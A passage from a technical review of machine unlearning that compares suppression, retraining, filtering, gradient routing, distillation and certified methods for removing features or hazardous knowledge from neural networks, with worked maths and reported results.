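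The choice of layers matters as much as the formula. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), researchers changed which sport a language model associated with each athlete in a set. When they chose the components to edit by tracing effects on the output, probes in early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly. Editing the components that look up the fact left the least trace of the original sport. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", wouldn't count either edit as unlearning, because both aim for a chosen answer rather than the model that training without the data would have produced.

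### Two features on one axis

In most of these studies, nobody knows exactly where the network stores the feature, so it is hard to say what an edit destroyed. Samanta and colleagues avoided this problem by using a network with 16 features and 4 hidden numbers, which is small enough to trace every contribution.

Each feature is present with a probability of 10 per cent, in which case its input number lies between 0.2 and 1. Otherwise the number is zero. An encoder E computes the hidden numbers, and a decoder U tries to reconstruct the input from them:

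h = Ex, x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b).

Here h is the list of 4 hidden numbers, not a mask direction. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The developer wants to keep feature A and get rid of feature B. In the main experiment, the researchers fixed the encoder so that A and B pushed the hidden numbers in opposite directions along one axis, each with strength 0.2. They trained 100 such networks from different random starting points.

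This arrangement limits what a linear edit can do. Let u and v be the directions of A and B, each of length 1, and let ρ be their cosine similarity. We want a matrix P that keeps A, so that Pu = u, and removes B, so that Pv = 0. Split u into a part along v and a part along a perpendicular direction s of length 1:

u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s.

Applying P to both sides gives u = √(1 − ρ²) Ps. Since u has length 1, Ps must have length 1/√(1 − ρ²). The norm of P, which is the most it can stretch any vector, is therefore at least that large:

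‖P‖ ≥ (1 − ρ²)^(−1/2).

The bound is 1.15 at ρ = −0.5, 2.3 at −0.9 and 7.1 at −0.99. The edit must amplify anything else that lies along s, including other features and noise. No such matrix exists at ρ = −1, where A and B share an axis.

Suppressing B at the output avoids the conflict. Samanta and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder with an extra penalty on B's output. They compared this with deleting the shared axis in 30 networks. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher B output than a random input without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both interventions lowered B's AUROC from 0.853 to about 0.5. Deleting the axis raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046, while suppression didn't change it. LEACE damaged A about as much as deleting the axis did.

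A small output isn't enough to hide a feature. When the researchers divided B's output by 17, its AUROC stayed at 0.853, because inputs containing B still tended to produce larger outputs than inputs without it. Training usually went further and pushed B's score, the number that goes into ReLU, below zero for nearly all inputs. ReLU turns every negative score into zero, so those inputs all produced the same output.

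### A real recovery and a false one

The scores behind those zeros still contained useful information. In all 100 networks, increasing B raised its score, though the score stayed negative. Samanta and colleagues tried two ways to restore B. One reset B's bias to a value saved before suppression. The other replaced ReLU with the absolute value of the score, so a large negative score became a large output.

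To see why the results differ, suppose that B alone raises the score by 1, A alone lowers it by 1, and suppression has set the bias to −2.

| Input | Score | Suppressed output | Output with bias reset to 0 | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A only | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Resetting the bias makes the output respond to B alone. Taking the absolute value also produces an output when B is present, but produces larger ones when it is absent. The measurements from the 100 networks follow the same pattern (the errors are mean squared differences from the correct value of B):

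| Network | AUROC for B | Error when B is present | Error when B is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.505 | 0.397 | 0.000 |
| Bias restored | 0.815 | 0.223 | 0.001 |
| Absolute value | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.912 |

The two methods differ on inputs without B, but a researcher who tested only inputs with B would miss this, because both methods reduce the error there by nearly the same amount. With the absolute value, the network's output indicates B even when the input is empty, and its AUROC is far below chance because it usually gives higher outputs to inputs that lack B than to inputs that contain it. A recovery test therefore needs target-absent controls, which are inputs on which a network that has really recovered the feature should not indicate its presence.

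Samanta and colleagues apply this lesson to their own side experiment with a small transformer. Changing one of its biases raised the average probability of a suppressed token from 0.0031 to 0.0035. Raising a token's bias raises its probability on any input, so without target-absent controls the increase isn't evidence that the model recovered anything.

The successful recovery was only partial. The network with the restored bias detected B in 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained it, using a threshold chosen to give about 1 per cent false alarms. When A and B occur together, they partly cancel out in the hidden numbers. An input with A at 0.3 and no B has the same effect on those numbers as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no readout can get B right for both.

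Resetting the bias was also less effective in other networks. When the researchers let the encoder learn its own directions before freezing it, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression. With a second trainable layer between the encoder and the output, restoring the bias brought the AUROC to only 0.538, because suppression had changed that layer too. By contrast, when the researchers replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function that doesn't turn all negative numbers into zero, B's output became about 20 times smaller but its AUROC stayed at 0.851 without any repair.

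### Letting the encoder change

Samanta and colleagues had fixed the encoder, which is partly why B survived in the hidden numbers. They say this survival is not a finding, so they repeated the suppression with an encoder that could learn at the same rate as the decoder.

B's contribution to the hidden numbers shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias no longer helped (AUROC 0.501), and the AUROC of a linear probe of the hidden numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511, close to chance. A more flexible probe, built from many small decision trees, still detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. This probe also fell to chance (0.502) when the researchers added a little noise to the hidden numbers, so what remained of B was faint and easy to disturb.

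To test whether the penalty on B's output caused the shrinkage, the researchers took 30 networks that had learned to suppress B while their encoders were frozen, unfroze the encoders, and trained the networks further in three ways.

| Further training | B's contribution afterwards | Linear probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| Only the other 15 outputs, with B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
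| Only B's own output | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training only the other outputs shrank B almost to nothing, even though this never penalised B's own output. This happened only when B appeared in the inputs. B was independent of the other features, so it couldn't help reconstruct them, but it shared 4 hidden numbers with them and disturbed their outputs. The network could therefore reduce its error by shrinking B's contribution.

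Samanta and colleagues prove a version of this explanation. If v is B's contribution to the hidden numbers, the error on the other outputs is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv,

where σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, and H describes how strongly the other outputs respond to changes in each direction. The last term is never negative, so training pushes v towards zero in every direction that affects the other outputs. It has no reason to shrink v in a direction that they ignore. The proof assumes that B is independent of the other features and that the rest of the network stays fixed, which was not strictly true in the experiment.

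The pressure weakens B only when the network no longer has to output it. In a comparison where the encoder could change but the researchers never penalised B's output, B's contribution averaged 0.34 at the end of training. This suggests that a developer who suppresses an output and then keeps training the whole network on its other tasks might weaken the hidden feature as a side effect.

### From 16 features to a large model

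A counterexample in a small network can disprove a general rule, such as the rule that a feature is gone if a repair fails. But these experiments can't show how often large models contain features hidden in this way, or whether unlearning methods for language models shrink features through the same pressure, and Samanta and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

Each feature in the small network is a separate input number, so researchers can calculate its contribution exactly, whereas they can only estimate where a language model represents a piece of biology. Resetting the bias also required a copy saved before suppression, which someone with only the edited model wouldn't have.

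The assumption that features are independent is probably the least realistic. Dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary biology, so a model trained to retain ordinary biology may benefit from representations that also support the dangerous kind. Samanta and colleagues note that when features are correlated, training can reward the network for keeping some of the unwanted feature. Further training on permitted subjects might then preserve hazardous knowledge instead of gradually removing it.

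## What retraining does and does not remove

Developers who say they "retrained" a model to remove a feature may mean any of four procedures, which have different results. They may have trained it from scratch on data without the feature, restarted from a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved earlier in training), fine-tuned the current model on corrected data, or trained only a new last layer.

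| Procedure | What it guarantees | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch without the data | The deleted examples never influenced the weights | The feature, if the remaining data also teach it |
| Restarting from a pretrained checkpoint | Data used only after the checkpoint have no influence, if the new training leaves them out | Everything the network learned before the checkpoint |
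| Fine-tuning on corrected data | Nothing about the inside of the network | The layers that compute the feature |
| Training a new last layer | The earlier layers stay exactly as they were | The feature, in every layer but the last |

Even training from scratch guarantees only that the new network hasn't seen the deleted examples. Suppose the developers of the skin classifier delete every photograph with a patch and start again. In the ISIC copy described earlier, this would remove nearly half of the benign images, and Anders and colleagues warn that such deletions also lose useful features. The new classifier couldn't have learned from those photographs that patches mean "benign", but it might still represent patches, because other images contain similar colours and edges.

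Restarting from a checkpoint takes less compute than retraining from scratch. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, started their skin classifiers from pretrained networks. Going back to such a checkpoint undoes what the network learned from the skin images, but keeps anything it had already learned about coloured patches. Jang and colleagues could restore a forgotten class even in their retrained comparison network, which had started from a pretrained checkpoint.

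In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the starting weights. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second, the "oracle", on the English alone. Then they trained two students to copy the oracle's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up matching the oracle almost perfectly. When the researchers fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual weights learned it quickly, while the other was about as slow as the oracle. Since both students had copied the same outputs, the faster one must have kept something useful for Korean from its old weights.

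### Fine-tuning against an artifact

Alongside their mask, Anders and colleagues proposed a fine-tuning method called augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC). It keeps the images with the artifact and adds the artifact to images of the other classes, so that its presence no longer helps to predict the label. The developer can paste a simple artifact, such as a watermark, into the images. For other artifacts, the developer estimates the artifact's direction in a chosen layer, as for P-ClArC, and moves randomly chosen activations towards the average for images with the artifact. The layers before that point stay frozen to keep the direction fixed, while the layers after it learn to ignore the direction.

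On coloured handwritten digits, some of the original networks were only 10 per cent accurate when every test digit had the misleading colour. After A-ClArC, their accuracy was about 99 per cent, almost the same as on ordinary test digits. Results on ImageNet photographs were mixed. When the researchers pasted a jigsaw pattern into every test image, accuracy fell sharply in a control network fine-tuned on unmodified images, but A-ClArC raised it to about 50 per cent. The method made little difference for a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks. Adding the artifact inside the network worked better, but the test added the same direction that the network had learned to ignore. Heatmaps confirmed the improvement for several artifacts but not for a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas.

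Unlike P-ClArC, A-ClArC lets the network adapt its weights. But when it is applied to an inner layer, the layers before that point are frozen and compute the artifact exactly as they did before. The later layers learn weights that suppress the artifact without removing it from the network.

Dreyer and colleagues developed RR-ClArC ("right reason" ClArC), which penalises the network directly for responding to the artifact. During fine-tuning, it adds this term to the training loss:

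L = (∇f(a) · h)².

Here h is the artifact's direction, and ∇f(a) is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, which describes how the output responds to a small change in each of them. In the two-number network, the gradient is the readout weights, (1, 1), and h is (0, 1). The penalty is 1² = 1, and it disappears only when the second weight reaches zero, the same change the direct edit made.

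The table shows results on ISIC images, where the artifact was a message hidden in the pixel values. All figures are percentage accuracy.

| Network | Clean: uncorrected | Clean: A-ClArC | Clean: RR-ClArC | Artifact: uncorrected | Artifact: A-ClArC | Artifact: RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 34.9 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 81.8 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 65.0 | 71.2 |
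| EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 72.8 | 75.6 |

Across three networks and four data sets, RR-ClArC was at least as accurate on images with the artifact as every other method tested. It increased VGG-16's training time by about 20 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while A-ClArC did not increase it.

A network could still use the artifact after retraining had improved its accuracy. One test measured how often a small increase along the artifact's direction raised the output for the affected class. A network that didn't depend on the artifact would be expected to score about 50 per cent. For ResNet-18 on the ISIC images, the figure was still 98 per cent after A-ClArC and 76 per cent after RR-ClArC. This measure doesn't include the size of the response, so the remaining effect may have been small.

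RR-ClArC can also target a single class. A timestamp in the corner of a photograph shouldn't help a network recognise a tench (a kind of fish), but similar digits may help it recognise a digital clock. A-ClArC and P-ClArC reduced accuracy on such related classes, while RR-ClArC preserved that accuracy when it penalised only the tench output. In this case, the correction succeeds only if the network keeps the feature.

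### Training a new last layer

The best-known method of this kind is deep feature reweighting, which *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) popularized. The developer replaces the last layer of a trained network and trains only the new layer, using a small data set in which every combination of class and artifact is equally common. The paper argues that ordinary training already teaches a network the relevant features well enough, even if its predictions rely on the artifact, so only the weights that combine those features need correcting.

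Retraining the last layer can cancel an artifact's effect on the predictions, but the earlier layers still encode the artifact in full. Training another last layer on the original, unbalanced data would probably bring the old behaviour back.

Sometimes the predictions don't fully recover either. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* tested the method on medical images and found that it can raise accuracy on the worst-affected group, but the classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. One possible reason is that the last layer can use only the information it receives. If the previous layer output only the sum of the lesion evidence and the ruler evidence, no new weight could separate the two. For the ISIC patches, a balanced set would also need malignant images with patches, and the copy of the dataset described earlier has none.

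### When retraining produces a stored mask

Training from scratch can also end in the same weights as an edit. Take the two-number network, whose first layer just copies its inputs, and train a new readout on patients for whom the ruler is unrelated to both the lesion evidence and the diagnosis. Let x be the lesion evidence, r the strength of the ruler and r̄ its average. For any readout weights w₁ and w₂ and any bias b,

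average loss of (w₁x + w₂r + b) ≥ average loss of (w₁x + w₂r̄ + b).

Like the LEACE result, this follows from convexity, because replacing a varying quantity with its average can't increase the average of a convex loss. The right-hand side is the loss of a readout that ignores the ruler and has a bias of b + w₂r̄. With logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes, the inequality is strict unless w₂ is zero or the ruler never varies, so the best readout gives the ruler a weight of exactly zero. If the data also lead to a first weight of 1 and a bias of −3, the new network is identical to the edited one.

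No test of the two networks' internals or behavior could then reveal which one once relied on rulers. Both pass the ruler feature to the readout, and both would use it again if someone set the second weight to 1. Calling the edited network "suppressed" and the retrained one "clean" describes only their histories.

Fine-tuning both layers may remove more, depending on the starting weights. Let u be the first-layer weight that copies the ruler and v the readout weight that uses it. The ruler affects the score only through the product uv, so the gradient for u is proportional to v and the gradient for v to u. With very small training steps, u² − v² therefore stays constant.

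If u and v both start at 1, they shrink towards zero together and the ruler signal fades from the activations. A network that starts with u = 2 and v = 0.5 initially gives every patient the same score as the first network, but when the same training brings its v to zero, u only falls to √3.75, or about 1.94. Its first layer still passes on the ruler signal at nearly full strength, and further training of this kind doesn't change u. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, would eventually remove the signal.

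### Retraining can also add a feature

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that a retrained model can contain a feature the original never had. This contradicts the common view that unlearning only subtracts something from the original model.

Their data come from two distributions. A share 1 − ε of the examples belongs to a group that the developer keeps, and a share ε to a group that the developer later deletes. Each input has a shortcut s, which predicts the label y (1 or −1) perfectly in both groups, and two further numbers, z₁ and z₂. Neither of these numbers predicts the label alone, but their product does, a pattern called XOR. The product is εy for the kept examples and −(1 − ε)y for the deleted ones. Averaged over all the data, the product times the label is

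(1 − ε) × ε − ε × (1 − ε) = 0.

On the full data, the two groups cancel out and only the shortcut is useful. After the deletion, the product also predicts every label.

The network's score is a·s + ½(p · z)² − ½(q · z)², where s is the shortcut, z is the pair (z₁, z₂), and a, p and q are learned in training. The difference between the two squares can represent the product z₁z₂, which is the XOR feature. By Theorem 4.1, as training on the full data continues, the shortcut dominates and the XOR feature's strength stays at zero. By the same theorem, training from scratch on the kept examples makes the XOR feature emerge, and the shortcut's strength relative to it falls to zero as training continues, although the shortcut still predicts every label. The squared terms outgrow the shortcut term because their growth speeds up as their weights get larger, while the shortcut term's growth does not.

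The theorem holds however small the deleted group is, but the examples in a small group have to be unusual. If ε is 0.01, the product has a size of 0.99 in the deleted examples and 0.01 in the kept ones. Dolgova and colleagues point out that the inputs as a whole can still be similar in size if the shortcut is large. The result shows that a small deletion can have this effect, but not that an ordinary small deletion usually does.

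Theorem 4.2 concerns two unlearning methods that start from the full-data model. One trains it on random labels for the deleted examples, and the other combines this with fine-tuning on the kept examples. With both, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to that of the XOR feature approaches

(1 − ε) / 2ε.

The ratio is 49.5 for ε = 0.01, whereas under retraining it approaches zero. A third method, gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse on the deleted examples. It eventually reaches the same balance of features as retraining, but another theorem shows that this can take almost as long as retraining.

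Such differences can show up as soon as training resumes. Suppose that in the two-number network, our patient's activation is (2, 0) in a retrained version and (2, 3) in an edited version. Both versions have readout weights of (1, 0) and give the same score. A training step on this patient changes the readout weights by k times the activation, which is (2k, 0) in the retrained version and (2k, 3k) in the edited one. These changes alter the patient's score by 4k in the retrained version and 13k in the edited one. Dolgova and colleagues prove more generally that if two models agree on their outputs but encode different features, one training step on the last layer can make them disagree.

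Researchers tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier after deleting 20 of the 100 classes from its training data. Most methods did well on standard unlearning tests, but none closely reproduced the features of a retrained network. Some kept features that retraining would have dropped, and others lacked features that it would have kept or gained. To measure how much missing features hurt performance, the researchers froze each network and trained a new last layer to recognise flowers.

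| Network | Retrained features missing (0 = none) | Accuracy on flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 0.000 | 90.3 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.7 |
| Fine-tuning baseline | 0.139 | 79.6 |
| Trained on random labels | 0.160 | 75.5 |

For one of the methods, adding the missing features back recovered most of the lost accuracy, but adding random features didn't. Accuracy therefore seems to have dropped because those particular features were missing. A developer who fine-tunes away an unwanted class may damage the network in ways that tests on the original task don't reveal.

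### Filtering the data first

Another approach is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), after filtering out text related to biological threats. They first compiled a list of keywords from 24,453 relevant documents. A small language model, trained to separate hazardous text from ordinary biology, then checked each document that contained at least two of these keywords. A stricter version skipped this check and deleted every flagged document, 8.42 per cent of the main training set.

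The models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues applied after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, but a developer who has already trained an unfiltered model must train a new one.

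Filtering training data limits what a model memorises. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool, so filtering had not removed the general ability to work with such information.

The result also depends on how well the filter sorts documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at one setting, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. A less strict setting would keep more harmless biology but let more hazardous text through.

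### Reserving part of the network for deletion

Developers can also train a model on the hazardous data but control which part of the network learns from them. For each example, training computes a gradient for every weight, which determines how that weight should change. *Gradient Routing* (2024) masks these gradients differently depending on the example, so that chosen data change only a chosen part of the network. Developers can then delete that part.

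Shilov and colleagues refined this idea as selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve a few attention heads and MLP units in each layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being about that subject can change only the reserved weights. While training on some of the permitted text, they set the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This is a form of pruning, but the training discourages copies of the feature in other units.

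SGTM can work with imperfect labels. In one test, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and used SGTM to delete what it had learned of Spanish. They left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as one trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million. The researchers found that even unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, presumably because these had already specialised in the language.

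Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and deleted its knowledge of biology. They then measured how much fine-tuning the model needed to predict biology text as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 |
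| SGTM | 350 |

SGTM needed 5 to 6 per cent more computing power to reach the same performance on general text. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, because the models were too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the approach to several subjects at once. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) add a small module for each subject to every MLP layer. When the model trains on virology text, the shared core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, but the text always updates the module and only sometimes updates the core. With four modules, the developer can produce 16 versions of the model from one training run by leaving out different combinations of modules.

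Roland and colleagues report performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 80 per cent of its training. The table gives their results for children's stories, with four of the 48 topics assigned to modules. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make uninformative predictions on the unwanted text.

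| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models score 0.78 on topics they never saw, because all the stories share much of their language. Filtering is therefore a more informative baseline for the last column than zero. GRAM comes very close to that baseline, but a little fine-tuning almost completely reverses the effect of MaxEnt.

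Results were similar for an 800-million-parameter model trained on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of this model, while GRAM needed one. When half the data was unlabeled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85. GRAM's results were also close to filtering's in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

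Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as temporarily frozen while the model learns from virology text, but in the 800-million-parameter model, those weights also learned from about half of such text. A developer might accept this because it can improve general performance. In the tests on the children's stories, raising the share of removed-topic text that the general weights learned from, from none to all, improved the score on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97. However, it also raised the score on removed topics after fine-tuning from 0.78 to 0.97, at which point the separation had almost disappeared.

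Whether GRAM suppresses or removes a subject also depends on what the developer does with the module. A company that switches it off for some customers is using an inference-time mask, and anyone who obtained the complete file could switch it back on. If the company deletes the module before releasing the file, only what the core learned about the subject remains. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models. Roland and colleagues don't know how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. They also warn that heavily overlapping subjects may be impossible to separate with any method.

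### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh one

Filtering and gradient routing require a developer to decide before training what to remove. Distillation, which trains one model (the student) to copy another's outputs, can be done after training. In the experiment with English and Korean, the student that started from random weights copied the oracle without gaining a head start in Korean. Lee and colleagues then replaced the oracle with a model a developer could actually have, the original bilingual model after ordinary unlearning. Students that started from random weights and copied these unlearned models relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

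Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried a cheaper version, called UNDO, which only partly destroys the old weights. The student starts from

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αβN,

where θ₀ stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise and β sets its strength. With α = 0 the student keeps the old weights, and with α = β = 1 it starts completely fresh. Larger values of α damage more of the old network, which makes relearning harder but requires more training to repair the wanted abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power and needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

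The student also inherits the faults of the model it copies. One arithmetic test aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After unlearning with RMU, the model still solved 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems, and it solved only 62 per cent of the addition and subtraction problems. MaxEnt did better on both, with 1.3 and 80 per cent. Distillation made both models more resistant to relearning, but the results were weaker for the RMU model.

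## Four standards for saying a feature is gone

Researchers have tested whether a feature is gone by counting wrong answers, training probes and timing how fast a model relearns. These tests can give different results for the same model because they reflect different standards of what "gone" means. Under each standard, saying a feature is gone is a claim about every member of some set, so a developer has to specify the set before anyone can check the claim.

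| Standard | The feature is gone if | What the developer must state |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | for every input in a set X, changing the feature alone does not change the output | X |
| Representational | for every predictor in a class G and every chosen layer, the predictor reads the feature from the activations no better than a constant guess | G, the layers and the inputs |
| Counterfactual | for every training set D and every forget set F within it, the final weights have the same probability distribution as after training on D without F | the training procedure |
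| Recovery cost | for every recovery procedure in a set R, regaining the feature costs at least as much as in a model that never had it | R, the measure of cost, the target performance and the comparison model |

The behavioural wording suits a property of the input, such as a ruler in a photograph. Knowledge about pathogens isn't in the input, so the developer can instead require the model to assign the right answer to each question in X a probability no higher than chance.

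A system can come close to meeting the behavioural standard while still running the original weights. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes a system in which the original language model drafts each answer. The system rejects a draft if the original model assigns it a much higher probability than an unlearned version does. The original model then writes another draft without the rejected draft's content words. On two unlearning benchmarks, the system's scores on the forget set approached those of a model retrained without that data. Its answers also revealed no more about which data it was meant to forget than the retrained model's did.

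Whether a feature is gone by the representational standard depends on the class of predictors used to test for it. LEACE meets this standard for linear predictors at one layer, but in the chest-tube example a nonlinear predictor could still detect the tube.

The counterfactual standard refers to a distribution because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary randomly in training, so the same data can produce many different networks. The standard therefore applies to a procedure, and one set of weights is only a sample of what the procedure produces. *Position* calls this standard "exact machine unlearning" and would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for it and its approximate versions.

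Recovery cost has to be relative, because a model that never had a feature can usually learn it with enough training.

### Bounding what anyone could learn from the weights

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) developed the counterfactual standard for an attacker who has the weights. The attacker applies a "readout function" f, which can be any calculation on the weights, from running the network on one image to training it further. The term is therefore much broader than a network's readout layers.

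Let S be the procedure that scrubs the weights w, and S₀ a reference procedure that never uses the forget set. D is the full training data and Dᵣ the part to retain. Scrubbing is perfect for a given f if

KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | Dᵣ) ) = 0.

The left-hand distribution describes what the attacker sees after training on everything and scrubbing. The right-hand one describes what the attacker would see if training had used only the retained data. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

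KL(Q ‖ R) = Σ Q(w) ln(Q(w) / R(w)).

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. S₀ must not use the forget set, because if it did, S could leave the weights unchanged while S₀ retrained on all the data, and the divergence would be zero even though the network had forgotten nothing.

Nobody knows which f an attacker will choose, but Golatkar and colleagues prove that for every f,

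KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | Dᵣ) ) ≤ KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | Dᵣ) ).

A developer who makes the two weight distributions similar is therefore protected against all readout functions at once. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which holds that no calculation on data can make two sources of the data easier to tell apart. Suppose that training can end in only three settings of the weights:

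| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after scrubbing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability in the reference | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.102 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If f has the same value for settings 1 and 2, an attacker who sees only that value can't distinguish them, and their probabilities add up to 0.8 in both rows. The divergence falls to zero. If f merges settings 2 and 3 instead, the rows become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7), with a divergence of 0.087. Merging settings can never increase the divergence, because of the log-sum inequality:

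(Σ Q) ln(Σ Q / Σ R) ≤ Σ Q ln(Q / R),

where the sums run over the settings that f merges. Adding this up over all values of f gives the theorem.

The divergence also limits what the attacker can learn about the forgotten data. Let Y be any attribute of the forget set, such as whether it includes a certain person. Golatkar and colleagues prove that the information f reveals about Y is at most the divergence, averaged over possible forget sets. The attacker can learn about Y only through the weights, so this information can't exceed what f reveals about the forget set as a whole. What f reveals about the forget set equals the average divergence of f's distribution from its mean across forget sets. Replacing that mean with any other fixed distribution can't lower the average, and the reference distribution is fixed because S₀ never uses the forget set.

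Probe accuracy and relearning time are also functions of the weights, so a procedure that meets the counterfactual standard exactly must match retraining on both. It needn't reduce probe accuracy to chance. Golatkar and colleagues point out that anyone can infer that forgotten photographs of faces probably showed two eyes, so their bound covers only information that could not have been learned from the retained data.

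Adding enough random noise to the weights would bring the divergence close to zero, but it would also ruin the network. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise the loss on the retained data plus a multiple of the divergence. One of their methods adds the most noise to the weights that matter least for the retained data. They tested it on a small image classifier that had to forget 100 images from one of its ten classes.

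| Network | Error on forgotten images (%) | Error on test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| Retrained without the images | 19.3 | 14.6 |
| Class deleted from the last layer | 100.0 | 21.0 |
| Noise added to the weights | 23.3 | 19.8 |

The retrained network still recognises most of the forgotten images, because it learned from others like them. Deleting the class gives the worst score on those images but is far from the counterfactual standard. Training on random labels, another crude method, left the network with an unusual pattern of confidence on the forgotten images, which could make them easier for an attacker to notice than before.

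The noise method's guarantee was weak in this test. The upper bound on the remaining information was about 33,000 nats, or 330 per forgotten image, and one bit is enough to reveal whether an image was in the training data. The true leak may be much smaller. On a simple logistic regression problem, where the researchers could estimate the distributions by training 100 times, the divergence after scrubbing was below 1 nat. The bound for the image classifier excludes anything the network learned in pretraining.

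### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning allows a small difference from the reference and proves that a procedure stays within it. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use a definition borrowed from differential privacy, a theory of how much an algorithm's output can reveal about its data. Let U be the weights after unlearning and A the weights from some algorithm that never had the forget set. For every set O of possible weights,

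Pr[U ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[A ∈ O] + δ,

and the same must hold with U and A exchanged. With their settings of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one algorithm as under the other, apart from a margin of one in 100,000.

Most early methods worked only for convex losses, as in logistic regression. With a suitable convex loss, training has a single best solution. A developer can estimate how far that solution moves when some examples are removed from the training data, then add enough noise to hide the error in the estimate. A neural network's loss has many low points, and removing a few examples may lead training to a different one. Later methods didn't need a convex loss, but they usually required a known limit on how quickly the loss's gradient can change, which developers can't easily calculate for a modern network.

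Koloskova and colleagues avoid both requirements. They shrink the weights to a maximum size C₀, then fine-tune on the retained data for T steps, limiting each gradient to size C₁ and adding noise at every step. The guarantee holds if the variance of the noise is

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T),

where γ is the step size. Nothing in the formula depends on the shape of the loss. The noise at first destroyed nearly all of an image classifier's accuracy, but ordinary fine-tuning then restored it faster than retraining could. The classifier reached 50 per cent accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining.

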